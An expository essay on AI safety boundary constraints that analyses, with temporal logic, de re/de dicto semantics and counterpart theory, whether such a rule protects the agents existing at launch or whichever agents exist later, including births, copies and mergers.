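# Protecting the agents that exist now or whatever agents exist later: snapshot and tracking readings of a boundary constraint

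## Boundary constraints and the agents they name

In AI safety research, a boundary constraint is a rule that forbids an AI system or any other powerful actor from crossing or breaking the boundaries that separate agents from their surroundings. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or another AI system. Its boundary, which some writers call a membrane, is the layer through which the agent and its surroundings affect each other. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects examples from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network firewall and a national border.

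A boundary constraint is appealing largely because it requires far less than a full account of human values. But it does require a list of agents, and which agents exist changes as people die and are born. Software agents could also split into copies or merge. Whoever issues the rule must decide whether it protects the particular agents that existed when it was issued (the snapshot reading) or whichever agents exist at each moment (the tracking reading). Philosophers draw the same distinction between rules about particular individuals and rules about whoever fits a description.

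### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Researchers often model a boundary as a Markov blanket, a term from statistics for a set of variables that lies between the inside of a system and everything outside it. Anyone who knows the values of these variables learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or about the outside by looking at the inside. The blanket's sensory variables, such as the state of a person's retina, carry influence inward, and its active variables, such as the state of the muscles that move the hands and tongue, carry influence outward.

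Real systems fit this picture only roughly. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes nested blankets, in which each cell in a body maintains its own and the organism has a larger one around them all. Counting the agents in a region therefore requires first choosing a level. Technology can also move a boundary over time, which *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) connects with the loss of autonomy people may suffer when AI assistants take over some of their tasks. According to *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), every real boundary leaks information, and because agents move and change, no fixed set of raw measurements can form a blanket around one. The paper proposes looking for features that stay constant while the agent moves, which implies that even following a single agent through time requires some theory.

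### Prohibitions and preferences

Critch worked out the mathematics in his essay *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) and hoped to apply it to eight problems in AI alignment, including containing an AI system, getting it to accept correction, and stopping it from optimizing harder than anyone intended. He also conjectured that colonies of living things tend to develop protocols for respecting boundaries, because different parties can recognise a boundary without sharing tastes.

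David Dalrymple (davidad), who led the British government-funded research programme Safeguarded AI until 2026, wants something narrower. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he aims to "formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy" and, at the most ambitious, excluding humans from cooperation. The strategy dates from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), which proposed what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that people can write down a set of features of the world's future course, each scored at zero or below, such that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety highly probable. He was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of work on boundaries.

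Unlike a boundary constraint, whose score cannot rise above zero, a goal of satisfying preferences ranks every available action, and there is nearly always some way to score higher. A constraint only rules out some actions and leaves the rest unranked. It also requires less knowledge. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives the example of a bacterium, whose boundary we can probably respect by leaving its membrane intact, whereas to satisfy its preferences we would first have to find out what they are. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because he can define them with general tools such as causation and mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another).

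A boundary constraint does not cover the many harms that cross no boundary. One reply in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* defines "piercing" a boundary as making a model that treats the agent as a separate unit predict less accurately than it otherwise would have. By that test, withholding a cure from a dying person is not a violation, and destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely isn't either. The reply therefore proposes adding a few positive goals, such as clean water, to the prohibitions. The constraint also doesn't cover cancer, which grows inside the blanket, whereas violence and pandemics come from outside.

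Some crossings are welcome. davidad worries that an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient who has consented. Critch addresses this kind of case with the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If each opens by its own decision process, the exchange crosses their boundaries without violating them.

Another reader of the essay on membranes argues that a malicious actor could hurt a man called Steve without touching his boundary, by creating minds that Steve cares about and hurting them in secret. This is a good objection to the claim that the rule keeps Steve safe. But if the rule also covers the new minds, hurting them may break it directly, so the strength of the objection depends partly on which agents the rule covers.

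### How Critch's definition depends on time

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain: a series of complete world states, one per time step, in which each state depends only on the one before. He then picks out one living system and divides every world state into the system's inside (its "viscera", V), the active half of its boundary, the passive half, and the environment E. With Act and Pas for the two halves of the boundary, the inward leak at step t is

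Infil_t = I( V_{t+1}, Act_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, Act_t, Pas_t )

Here I stands for conditional mutual information. The formula measures how much better an observer who knows the system's present state could predict its inside and its actions one step later by also knowing the environment's present state. Critch combines the values for all steps, for instance by taking the average or the maximum, and calls the result infiltration. Infiltration is zero when the environment affects the inside only through the passive boundary. A letter adds nothing to it because the letter reaches its reader's thoughts through the eyes, while an electrode in the brain adds a lot. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure of what gets out other than through the system's actions.

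Time also matters in Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions that maintain its own boundary. He tests this by measuring how well a decision rule based only on the system's inside and boundary predicts what the system does between two dates. A small error means that the boundary has stayed fairly intact and the system has survived as that particular decision-maker.

So the definition can be used to measure how well a boundary held for a given system over a given stretch of time, but it does not generate the list of systems. One could build a list from it by counting a system as existing at time t if some decision rule predicts it well around t. Someone would then have to choose how small the prediction error must be, and the choice would matter wherever agents begin or end gradually. A reader of Critch's essay raised such cases, asking whether a child has full boundaries at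 ten, fifteen or twenty, and how to treat a person who loses agency over years of dying.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad describes the formalism's notion of time as a "global discrete clock" and calls it clearly inadequate. He would prefer a partial order of causal precedence, in which one event comes before another only if the first can influence the second. Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of Cartesian frames is closely related to Critch's, thinks the time-embedded picture is wrong and wants to define boundaries without time.

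A rule about "the agents that exist now" depends on which agents exist at the same time. If events have only a causal order, two distant events may have no order, so someone has to stipulate which agents count as existing together. For people on one planet, any sensible stipulation gives practically the same list, but the snapshot reading still needs the stipulation once and the tracking reading needs it at every moment.

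### Whom the published proposals cover

Of the two, davidad has come closer to naming a protected population. In August 2022 he described a "night watchman", an AI system with supreme power that would only guarantee its citizens a baseline of security. *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023) reproduces the scoring rule, in which the overall score is that of the worst-off citizen, judged by how far anyone has violated their boundaries and how far they fall short of basic access to natural resources. Strictly, this is a goal of preventing violations by anybody, which goes further than a constraint on the watchman's own conduct. Citizens may include humans and AIs, but davidad gives no rule for how anyone becomes a citizen.

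Davidad's later wordings are no more definite about the date. In January 2023 he said his favourite target was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", where "existing" could mean existing when he wrote, when the system starts, or when it acts. According to *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he requires that an AI system's plans not violate "the natural boundaries of humans", with no date attached. In the 2024 exchange he agreed that he meant, to a first approximation, the boundaries around humans, to some degree those around plants and animals, and maybe those of nations and institutions. That describes the kinds of thing the rule covers but leaves the date open. The date matters in practice because he suggested that the system's top-level policy might run for some number of decades, long enough for births and deaths to replace a large part of any human population.

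Critch at one point speaks of humanity as a single living system that should perpetuate itself. On that view, births and deaths are internal turnover, much like the replacement of cells in a body, and the list of protected agents has one entry that never changes. But a rule that protected only humanity's boundary would not protect any particular person.

More recent work has moved away from the idea. ARIA (2026), the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, reported in April that davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann. According to a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he no longer believes the premise of his 2022 plan, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. Ammann set out the programme's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. One example she gives of a safety specification is an upper limit on the probability of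 a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. She mentions neither agents' boundaries nor a protected population, though harm presumably has to happen to someone. As of 2026, none of these proposals from Critch, davidad or Ammann specifies which agents the rule covers once the population has changed.

### The two readings in symbols

Let A_t be the set of agents that exist at time t, and let the protected set P_t be the set of agents the constraint covers at t. The constraint is issued at time 0. On both readings, the actor may not cross the boundary of any member of P_t at time t. The readings differ in which agents they include in P_t.

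- Snapshot: P_t = A_0 at every t.
- Tracking: P_t = A_t at every t.

The two sets are identical until someone arrives or leaves, so a developer who tests an AI system only on the launch-day population cannot tell which rule it follows. The readings differ over newcomers, who belong only to A_t, and over agents who have left, who belong only to A_0.

Both readings also need a membership test, a criterion for what counts as an agent. Somebody applies it once under the snapshot reading, to draw up the list, but under the tracking reading somebody, quite possibly the AI system itself, has to keep applying it. The snapshot reading also requires a way to tell whether a later agent is the same individual as one on the list.

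### A population that changes

A small example makes these needs concrete. Three agents, A, B and C, exist when the rule takes effect. It helps to think of them as minds that run as software, so that copying and merging are possible. (A plain letter names an agent; A_t, with its time subscript, is always a set.)

| Time | Event | Agents that exist (A_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rule takes effect | A, B, C |
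| 1 | D comes into existence | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A splits into two copies, A1 and A2 | A1, A2, B, C, D |
| 3 | B and C merge into M | A1, A2, D, M |
| 4 | Someone deletes A1 | A2, D, M |

D did not exist when the rule took effect. May the actor cross D's boundary? If not, when does the prohibition begin? One reader of the 2024 exchange with davidad raised the same issue for humans by asking when a fetus or a baby gets a boundary of its own.

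The case where A is copied is harder. Suppose that A1 and A2 both remember being A and that neither has the better claim to be the original. It is unclear whether A's place on the list passes to one of them, both, or neither. The table may even miscount the agents. Under functional decision theory, an agent reasons as if it were choosing for every system that runs the same computation. Critch observes that such an agent draws its boundary around all of those systems and considers them all to be itself. On that view, A1 and A2 might be a single agent in two places, at least until their experiences make them different.

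B and C might merge willingly, just as Alex and Bailey willingly swap DNA, in which case the merger itself violates nothing. But it is unclear what the actor then owes the merged agent, M. M could inherit B's protection, C's, both, or neither. If the actor later breaks M's boundary, it is also unclear whether that counts as one violation or two.

Then someone deletes A1. If the AI system bound by the rule did it, it is unclear whether the system destroyed A, destroyed a new agent, or only removed part of an agent that continues as A2. At time 4 there are again three agents, but none has a name from the original list.

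## De re and de dicto readings of a protective rule

Suppose a country adopts the rule "the president must always be guarded" while Rivera holds the office. When Chen succeeds her, the wording doesn't settle whom the guards should follow. On a de re reading ("about the thing"), the rule is tied to the individual, so the guards stay with Rivera for life and don't have to guard Chen. On a de dicto reading ("about what is said"), the rule applies to whoever fits the description, so the guards move to each new president.

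If we replace "the president" with "the agents", the de re reading is the snapshot reading of a boundary constraint and the de dicto reading is the tracking reading. Most of what logicians and linguists know about such sentences still applies, including a complication that the simple contrast leaves out. A rule can fix either its list of individuals or its test of what counts as an agent without fixing the other.

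### Rigid designators and the word "now"

A proper name normally keeps referring to the same individual. The philosopher Saul Kripke introduced the term rigid designator for an expression that picks out the same individual in every possible situation in which that individual exists. Most descriptions are not rigid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives an example involving time. "The Pope was born in Argentina" was false in 2012, when Benedict XVI was pope, but "Jorge Mario Bergoglio was born in Argentina" was already true. A snapshot rule could therefore list names. With billions of people to protect, and perhaps animals and software too, whoever writes the rule will probably prefer a description that stays fixed on the same individuals, as a list of names would.

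The word "now" can give a rule a snapshot reading even when the rule begins with "always." We normally evaluate a phrase inside "always" at each time that "always" covers. Hans Kamp's 1971 logic of "now" treats the word as an exception that refers to the time of speaking, however many other time expressions surround it. Hinrichs (1988), in *Tense, Quantifiers, and Contexts*, illustrates this with a sentence about a US Navy ship called Vincent: "Vincent rescued a ship yesterday which is now in Hawaii." The past tense and "yesterday" move the evaluation back a day, but "now" still means the time of speaking, so anyone checking the sentence has to keep a separate record of that time. In the same way, "always, everyone who is now an agent has protection" covers only those who are agents when the rule is stated.

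David Kaplan's invented word "dthat" is stronger still, because it turns a description into a name for whatever the description fits in the speaker's actual situation. If someone says "dthat [the president]" during Rivera's term, the phrase refers to Rivera at all times and in all hypothetical situations, including those in which she lost the election. A dated description such as "the president on 1 January 2026" picks out the same person at every time, but it would have picked out somebody else if the election had gone differently. So if a rule protects "the agents that exist on launch day", the list of protected agents is fixed only from launch day onward. Until then, anyone who can affect which agents will exist that day can affect the list.

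Both words depend on the occasion of use, and a standing instruction may be used many times. If an AI system rereads "protect the agents that exist now" every morning, and each reading counts as a fresh use, the list of protected agents can change daily. In Kaplan's terms, the character of "now" is the rule that it refers to the time of use, and its content on a given occasion is one particular time. Storing the words of the instruction preserves only their character. To keep the list fixed, the developer has to store the date as well, or the list itself. Courts face the same difficulty when they read old statutes.

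### The two readings in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds time operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every later time" and F means "at some later time". The quantifier ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is an x such that", and the arrow means "if ... then". With Agent(x) for "x is an agent" and Prot(x) for "x has protection", the two rules are:

- Snapshot: ∀x (Agent(x) → G Prot(x)). For every x that is an agent, always: x has protection.
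- Tracking: G ∀x (Agent(x) → Prot(x)). Always: for every x that is an agent, x has protection.

The formulas use the same symbols and differ only in scope, that is, in which part of the formula each operator governs. To apply the snapshot rule, we pick out the agents first and then follow each of them through time. To apply the tracking rule, we go to a later time first and look for agents there. (Strictly, G leaves out the present moment. Adding present agents' present protection to both rules fixes that and doesn't affect the comparison.)

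The difference also depends on what "every x" ranges over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes presentist quantification, which covers only what exists at the time in question, from eternalist quantification, which covers everything that ever exists. "Every human is born after 1888" is true if "every human" covers only people alive today, but false if it covers everyone who ever exists. On the eternalist reading, the order of the operators doesn't matter, because "everyone always has protection" and "always, everyone has protection" mean the same thing.

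We can restore the difference by adding a marker E(x) for "x exists at this time". The snapshot rule for everything that exists is then ∀x (E(x) → G Prot(x)), and the tracking rule is G ∀x (E(x) → Prot(x)). *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) uses the same device in a logic for verifying systems whose members come and go. Every possible object has a marker whose value is 0 before the object is created and after it is removed, and creating the object sets the value to 1. According to the encyclopedia, a formula is valid with presentist quantifiers exactly when its translation with the marker is valid with eternalist ones. People who disagree about whether future people "exist" in some sense can therefore still express the same two rules.

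### When one reading implies the other

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus studied in the 1940s when a quantifier and an operator such as "necessarily" can change places. To apply the temporal version of her work, let the things that exist at each time t be exactly the agents in A_t, so that Agent(x) can drop out of both rules. The snapshot rule becomes ∀x G Prot(x) and the tracking rule becomes G ∀x Prot(x). The inference from snapshot to tracking is then an instance of the Barcan formula for the future, in which φ stands for any condition:

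∀x G φ(x) → G ∀x φ(x)

The inference from tracking to snapshot is an instance of the converse Barcan formula:

G ∀x φ(x) → ∀x G φ(x)

The Barcan formula holds if no agents come into existence after the rule takes effect. Suppose that every present agent has protection at every later time, and let b be any agent that exists at some later time t. Since no new agents have come into existence, b already exists now, so b has protection at t. Every agent that exists at a later time therefore has protection at that time, as the tracking rule requires.

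The argument fails if new agents can be born, because "b exists at t" then doesn't imply "b exists now". Suppose the population is A, B and C, and D joins at time 1. An actor could respect A, B and C forever and destroy D on arrival, which would satisfy the snapshot rule but violate the tracking rule. The failure is easier to see in an equivalent form of the formula, F ∃x φ(x) → ∃x F φ(x). If φ means "lacks protection", the formula means that if there will ever be an agent without protection, then some agent alive today will at some time lack protection. This is false if the only agent who ever lacks protection has not yet been born.

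Goranko and Rumberg (2020), in *Supplement to Temporal Logic*, derive the Barcan formula assuming that the same individuals exist at all times. If everything will always be φ, then at every later time it was once true that everything would always be φ. They conclude that everything at the later time is φ. This last step is valid only if everything that exists at the later time already existed at the earlier time, which a newborn did not.

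For the converse, suppose that at every later time all the agents that exist then are protected. Let a be any present agent and t any later time. If no agents go out of existence, a still exists at t and so is protected. But if a no longer exists at t, the supposition does not imply that a is protected then, while the snapshot rule still requires it.

| What happens to the population | Does snapshot imply tracking? | Does tracking imply snapshot? |
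|---|---|---|
| Nobody arrives or leaves | Yes | Yes |
| Agents only arrive | No | Yes |
| Agents only leave | Yes | No |
| Agents arrive and leave | No | No |

According to the encyclopedia, the future Barcan formula is valid exactly where the domain never gains a member, and its converse exactly where the domain never loses one. *Nested Sequents for Quantified Modal Logics* (2023) lists the corresponding results for modal logics, which deal with possible worlds instead of times. Assuming a constant domain makes formal work easier, but it removes the distinction between the two readings unless someone adds an existence marker. *Definite Descriptions and Hybrid Tense Logic* (2024), for instance, makes this assumption in a logic designed for phrases like "the president", and the Barcan formula is provable there.

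The same gap can mislead someone who checks an AI system one step at a time. *Monodic temporal resolution*, which is about automated proof in temporal logic, contains a formula that applies here. Suppose that everyone is protected at the start, and that anyone protected at one step is still protected at the next. Then everyone is always protected if the population is constant, but not necessarily if it can grow, since a newcomer may arrive unprotected and stay that way. The conclusion does hold for a growing population if we replace the second premise with the premise that whenever everyone is protected at one step, everyone who exists at the next step is protected too. So proving that the system never withdraws protection from anyone doesn't prove that it obeys the tracking rule.

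For a boundary constraint, births matter more than deaths because a newcomer has a boundary that the actor can break, while a dead agent usually has none left. The snapshot rule's continuing duty toward the dead therefore usually requires nothing. Both rules forbid killing the original agents, since killing crosses a boundary while the victim still exists. The converse inference therefore nearly always holds in practice. The exceptions are cases where something stops counting as an agent but leaves behind something an actor could damage. A person in an irreversible coma might fail a test of agency and still have a living body, and a paused program might survive as a stored file. How common such cases are depends partly on the test of agency used.

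### Fixing the list and fixing the test

So far the two readings have differed only in when someone picks out the individuals. Readings can also differ in when the description must be true of those individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several readings of "A philosopher will be a king". On one, somebody who is a philosopher now will later be a king, perhaps after giving up philosophy. On another, somebody who exists now will later be a philosopher and a king at the same time. Both are about a person who exists now, but they apply the word "philosopher" at different times.

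The linguist Janet Dean Fodor noticed a more general version of this independence. In *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts* (1970), she considers the sentence "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's" and asks whether Charley has a particular coat in mind, and whether he himself thinks of what he wants as a coat like Bill's or only the speaker describes it that way. Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other, so the sentence has four readings.

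The de re/de dicto distinction, as philosophers usually draw it, accounts for two of the readings. On the de re reading, Charley wants one particular coat, and the speaker describes it as like Bill's. On the de dicto reading, any coat like Bill's will do, and Charley himself thinks of it that way. On what linguists now call the third reading, Charley has no particular coat in mind and may never have heard of Bill, but he has decided on a kind of coat that happens to be just like Bill's.

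Reordering the operators cannot produce the third reading. To leave the choice of coat open, "there is an x" has to go inside Charley's want, but to make the description the speaker's, "x is a coat like Bill's" has to go outside it. The x in the description is then outside the scope of "there is an x", so the formula no longer connects Bill's coat with what Charley wants to buy. Fodor calls this a paradox of scope. The remaining combination is a particular coat under Charley's own description. Fodor observes that the obvious formula for it seems to allow that the thing Charley wants to buy is in fact a porcupine, which he wants to be a coat like Bill's.

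Mürvet Enç found that nouns are similarly independent of tense. "Every fugitive is now in jail" would be absurd if the people had to be fugitives and prisoners at the same moment. "Every admiral was once a cadet" has a natural reading that covers past admirals as well as present ones, which the older logic of tense could not express. In that logic, the sentence could mean only that today's admirals were once cadets, or that at some past moment all the admirals were cadets. *Towards a referential analysis of temporal expressions* (Enç 1986) is part of a line of work in which she argued that tense governs only the verb and that the noun takes its time from the context.

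Hinrichs agrees that tense governs only the verb but objects to treating nouns like "I" and "there", whose reference depends on a single feature of the context. Understanding "former admiral" requires identifying the time under discussion and then an earlier time when the person was an admiral. Hinrichs therefore gives each noun its own slot for a time and a condition supplied by the context, such as membership of the Pacific Fleet. This seems right to me as a model for drafting, whatever its merits as linguistics, because a rule can state the dates that speakers leave to context.

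A boundary constraint needs at least two dates. One determines which individuals are candidates for protection, either those that existed on launch day (say, in 2026) or those that exist when the constraint is applied. The other determines which version of the membership test applies to them.

| | Judged by the 2026 test of agency | Judged by the test in force at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed list:** individuals that existed on launch day | A woman who passed the test on launch day keeps her protection for life, whatever people later decide about agency. | The 2026 test excludes elephants and the 2040 test includes them. An elephant alive on launch day gains protection in 2040, but her calf, born in 2030, does not. |
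| **Open list:** individuals that exist at the time | A child born in 2040 who passes the 2026 test has protection. A new kind of software that fails it has none, even if by 2040 nearly everyone regards such software as an agent. | The child and the software both have protection in 2040 if they pass the 2040 test, and either can lose it under a stricter test in 2050. |

The open list judged by the 2026 test is the counterpart of Fodor's third reading. The rule leaves open which individuals it will cover, just as Charley has no particular coat in mind, but the description still belongs to the people who issued the rule. The elephant is in the same position as the porcupine. She is on the list although she didn't fit the description when the list was drawn up.

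The formula for the tracking reading, P_t = A_t, fits either test, because it doesn't specify who decides what belongs in A_t or by what standard. The choice of test also affects the Barcan results, since updating the test can make the two readings protect different agents even if nobody is born or dies. If the test changes in 2040 to include a kind of software that has been running since 2026, the set of agents grows and the snapshot rule no longer implies the tracking rule. If the test becomes stricter and excludes an agent, the logical effect is the same as if that agent had died, except that the excluded individual still exists and can be harmed.

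Enç's fugitive example shows that the date of the test matters too. Between the escape and the arrest, the facts about the person change but the meaning of "fugitive" doesn't. A rule with a fixed list and a fixed test could likewise apply the test once, on launch day, or every year. Only testing once gives P_t = A_0. If a protected woman falls into an irreversible coma in 2030, she stays protected under a single test but might lose protection under an annual one.

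davidad's phrase "existing sentient beings" leaves open when the beings must exist, whose standard of sentience applies, and which year's version of that standard to use. Deciding that the rule should cover future generations settles only the first question.

### De re and de dicto in alignment research

AI researchers have applied the distinction mainly to what people want. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and specifies that he means this de dicto. If A buys apples because it believes H likes apples, but H prefers oranges, A still counts as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants. Christiano considers the de re version defensible but likes it less, because it adds problems that he thinks are less urgent and probably require different techniques.

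Christiano's definition of alignment usefully separates a system's motives from its knowledge, but it doesn't specify whom a protective rule covers. A system could be aligned in this sense with an operator who wants a snapshot rule or with one who wants a tracking rule.

*On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* comes closer. It considers an AI system that learns values by observing human behaviour and notices that humans care about humans. The system could come to care about humans as such (de re), about whatever has the qualities that make humans matter (de dicto), or about "us" (de se, "about oneself"), in which case AI systems would care about AI systems. One reader objected that this needn't be a problem for a robot that only learns what humans want, though it might be for a system meant to adopt human values as its own. The author replied that such adoption was the intended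 target, and that a robot that knew only that a human wants a cookie would understand too little to help intelligently.

The essay raises the question of who counts, but its de re option is not a snapshot, because "humans" names a kind that will include people born next year. In the table's terms, caring about humans as such means an open list with a fixed test. The de dicto option also has an open list, but with a more general test that AI systems might pass, perhaps better than humans do.

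Recent work on changing values is also about the test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems: choosing a target for alignment, finding out what people want, and the "dynamic" problem that the target may change. Its example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People might reasonably have judged that action aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, whatever they came to think later. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a fixed specification of values is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision, but not for an autonomous system whose operation changes the world people wrote the specification for.

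That is a reason to let the test of agency change, at least for powerful systems, but not a reason to add later agents to the list, since someone could revise the test every year and still apply it only to individuals that existed in 2026. Christiano's definition leaves the corresponding choice open even for a single person. If H names a particular operator, the system should keep trying to do what that person wants after the company hires a replacement, but if H is short for "the operator", it should switch to the replacement.

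## What births, deaths, copies and mergers do to each reading

The table below shows what each reading implies for the four events in the A, B and C example, assuming the actor bound by the rule is the one that deletes A1.

| Time | Event | Snapshot reading | Tracking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D comes into existence | The actor may cross D's boundary, then and at any later time. | The actor may not cross D's boundary from time 1 on. |
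| 2 | A splits into A1 and A2 | There is no verdict until someone decides whether A1, A2, both or neither counts as A. | Both copies have protection. |
| 3 | B and C merge into M | There is no verdict until someone decides whether M counts as B, as C or as both. | M has protection, as a single agent. |
| 4 | The actor deletes A1 | This is a violation only if A1 counts as A. | This is a violation if the rule covers the agents that existed just before the deletion, but not if it covers only those left afterwards. |

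The tracking reading still applies after the birth, the copying and the merger because it doesn't require comparing agents at different times. The snapshot reading gives a clear answer only about D. From time 2 on, its verdicts depend on what became of A, B and C, which a list of names doesn't show.

### Why a single list of individuals cannot represent copying

Formal models of changing systems often draw all their individuals from a single list. Some of the listed individuals exist at each moment, and a name that appears at two moments refers to the same individual both times. The existence marker E(x) is part of this approach, and it is enough to represent births and deaths.

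A universal list of agents isn't enough to represent copying. If A1 and A2 are both identical to A, they are identical to each other, so time 2 has one agent where there should be two. Mergers cause the same problem in reverse. If B and C are both identical to M, they were the same agent all along. Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, observe that with a universal list each step in time has to match individuals one to one, which rules out cloning. Such a model can only describe copying as A continuing and one new agent arriving, or as A ending and two new agents arriving. A snapshot rule protects one copy under the first description and neither under the second, so it never protects both.

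A universal list also determines whether an agent that disappears and returns is the same agent, a question its designer may never have considered. Gadducci and Trotta (2021), in *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics*, describe a system that moves back and forth between two states, with an item that appears only in the first. On a universal list, the item is the same individual every time it returns, although they argue that intuitively each appearance is a distinct item. Similarly, if someone deletes a software agent and later restores it from a backup, the restored program counts as the original agent under a universal list, and has the original's protection, simply because it has the same name.

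### Counterparts

David Lewis's *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968) offers an alternative for reasoning about possible worlds, which assumes that nothing exists in more than one world. What you might have done depends instead on your counterparts, the things in other worlds that resemble you closely in important respects. If another world contains twins who resemble you equally, and much more closely than anything else there does, both are your counterparts. Two people can also share a counterpart, and a person may have none in some worlds.

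Lewis compared the sameness between a person and a counterpart to the sameness between you today and you tomorrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterpart-theoretic Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic*, philosophers have since applied counterpart theory to time, where it might help with puzzles such as splitting and merging.

Gadducci and colleagues use counterparts in a temporal logic for networks whose parts change, which they formalised in the proof assistant Agda. Each moment has its own individuals, and a relation links earlier individuals to their later counterparts. An individual with no counterpart at the next step has ceased to exist, and one with two counterparts has split. If two individuals share a counterpart, they have merged. The version in Gadducci and Trotta allowed each individual at most one counterpart per step, so it could represent deletion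 and merging but not copying.

In the example, the links are as follows:

- **Time 0 to 1:** A, B and C each lead to themselves. Nothing leads to D.
- **Time 1 to 2:** A leads to both A1 and A2. B, C and D lead to themselves.
- **Time 2 to 3:** B and C both lead to M. A1, A2 and D lead to themselves.
- **Time 3 to 4:** A2, D and M lead to themselves. A1 leads to nothing.

If we follow the links from time 0 to time 4, A's only counterpart is A2, and B and C share the counterpart M.

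Following links in this way departs from Lewis, who denied that a counterpart of your counterpart must also be your counterpart, since small differences can add up until the resemblance is gone. In the temporal logic, any unbroken chain of links produces a counterpart, so an agent that changes a little every day remains A's counterpart however different it becomes. The logic doesn't settle the moral question of whether that agent still deserves A's protection.

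### Some counterpart or all counterparts

Let Safe(x) mean that the actor is not crossing x's boundary. The snapshot rule requires A to be always safe. Once an agent can have several counterparts or none, this can mean either of two things:

- **Some counterpart:** at every time, A has at least one counterpart that is safe.
- **All counterparts:** at every time, every counterpart that A has is safe.

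Gadducci and colleagues define "always" in the first way. They define "eventually" similarly, so A is eventually unsafe if at some time at least one of its counterparts is unsafe. "Never unsafe" therefore means that all counterparts are safe at all times. In ordinary temporal logic "always safe" and "never unsafe" are equivalent, but here they are different rules unless every agent has exactly one counterpart at each step. The paper adds a second family of operators that apply to all counterparts, because the ordinary operators can't express both rules without negation.

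| What the actor does | Some counterpart | All counterparts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes A before anyone has copied it | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Breaks into A1 and leaves A2 alone | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Deletes A1 and leaves A2 alone | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The all-counterparts rule permits deleting A because A then has no counterparts, and a statement about every member of an empty group is true, which logicians call vacuous truth. In one of the paper's examples, a network edge that has no counterparts at the next step satisfies the requirement that all of them be loops. The some-counterpart rule forbids deleting A, but once a copy exists, it lets the actor do anything to one of the two as long as the other is safe.

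The safe copy can change from day to day. Suppose the actor breaks into A1 on odd days and A2 on even days. Each day some counterpart of A is safe, so the actor obeys the rule, although neither copy is ever safe for two days running. The paper proves the general result that "always" no longer unfolds into "now, and always from the next step on". Unfolding would require a single next-step counterpart from which the rule continues to hold, and here there isn't one.

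Vacuous truth can affect rules about ordinary people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kripke's distinction between two readings of a claim such as "Joe Biden is necessarily human". On the weak reading, he is human in every world where he exists. On the strong reading, he is human in every world. Allen Hazen pointed out that this choice arises however we identify people across worlds. "Rivera is safe at every time when she exists" is a weak rule. Killing her still breaks it, but in a model with discrete steps she may go straight from being alive and unharmed to not existing, and then no state violates the rule.

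Lewis used all counterparts to interpret "necessarily", and admitted that this makes "everything actual necessarily exists" true even when something lacks a counterpart in some world. David Kaplan suggested requiring some counterpart in every world for necessity, and all counterparts in some world for possibility. The result is worse, because anything that lacks a counterpart somewhere is then possibly not identical to itself. Lewis also considered using "some counterpart" for both, but that would have meant giving up the equivalence between "necessarily" and "not possibly not". Gadducci and colleagues accept losing the corresponding equivalence for time. This loss seems minor for a protective rule, since its drafter can write two clauses, one requiring that a safe counterpart always exist and the other that no counterpart ever be unsafe.

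Together, those two clauses forbid the actor from deleting A outright and from harming one copy while sparing the other. They still permit the deletion of A1 at time 4, because A2 survives unharmed. The paper defines an individual as preserved if it exists now and has a counterpart at the next step. We can use this condition to forbid the deletion of A1 as well, by requiring that every counterpart of A be both safe and preserved at every time. A1 exists at time 3 and has no counterpart at time 4, so deleting it violates this stronger rule. However, the rule is also violated if A1 fails because of a hardware fault that the actor had nothing to do with. The condition describes states of the world but not who caused them, so a constraint on one actor's conduct would need a further clause about causation.

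### Mergers, pairs and newcomers

All of these rules permit the merger of B and C, even against their will, if the model records only the two agents before it and an unharmed M after it. B and C then each have M as a counterpart, and M is safe. Forbidding forced mergers requires a separate condition, such as Critch's condition that each party opens its boundary by its own decision. If the actor later breaks into M, that one act violates the snapshot rule twice, once for B and once for C, but violates the tracking rule only once.

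Suppose a rule requires that A and B always be safe together, and applies to all their counterparts. It tests only the times when both have counterparts, so once B is gone, it no longer restricts what the actor does to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem: in Lewis's system, "necessarily, a is F and b is G" doesn't imply "necessarily, a is F". Writing a separate clause for each agent avoids this.

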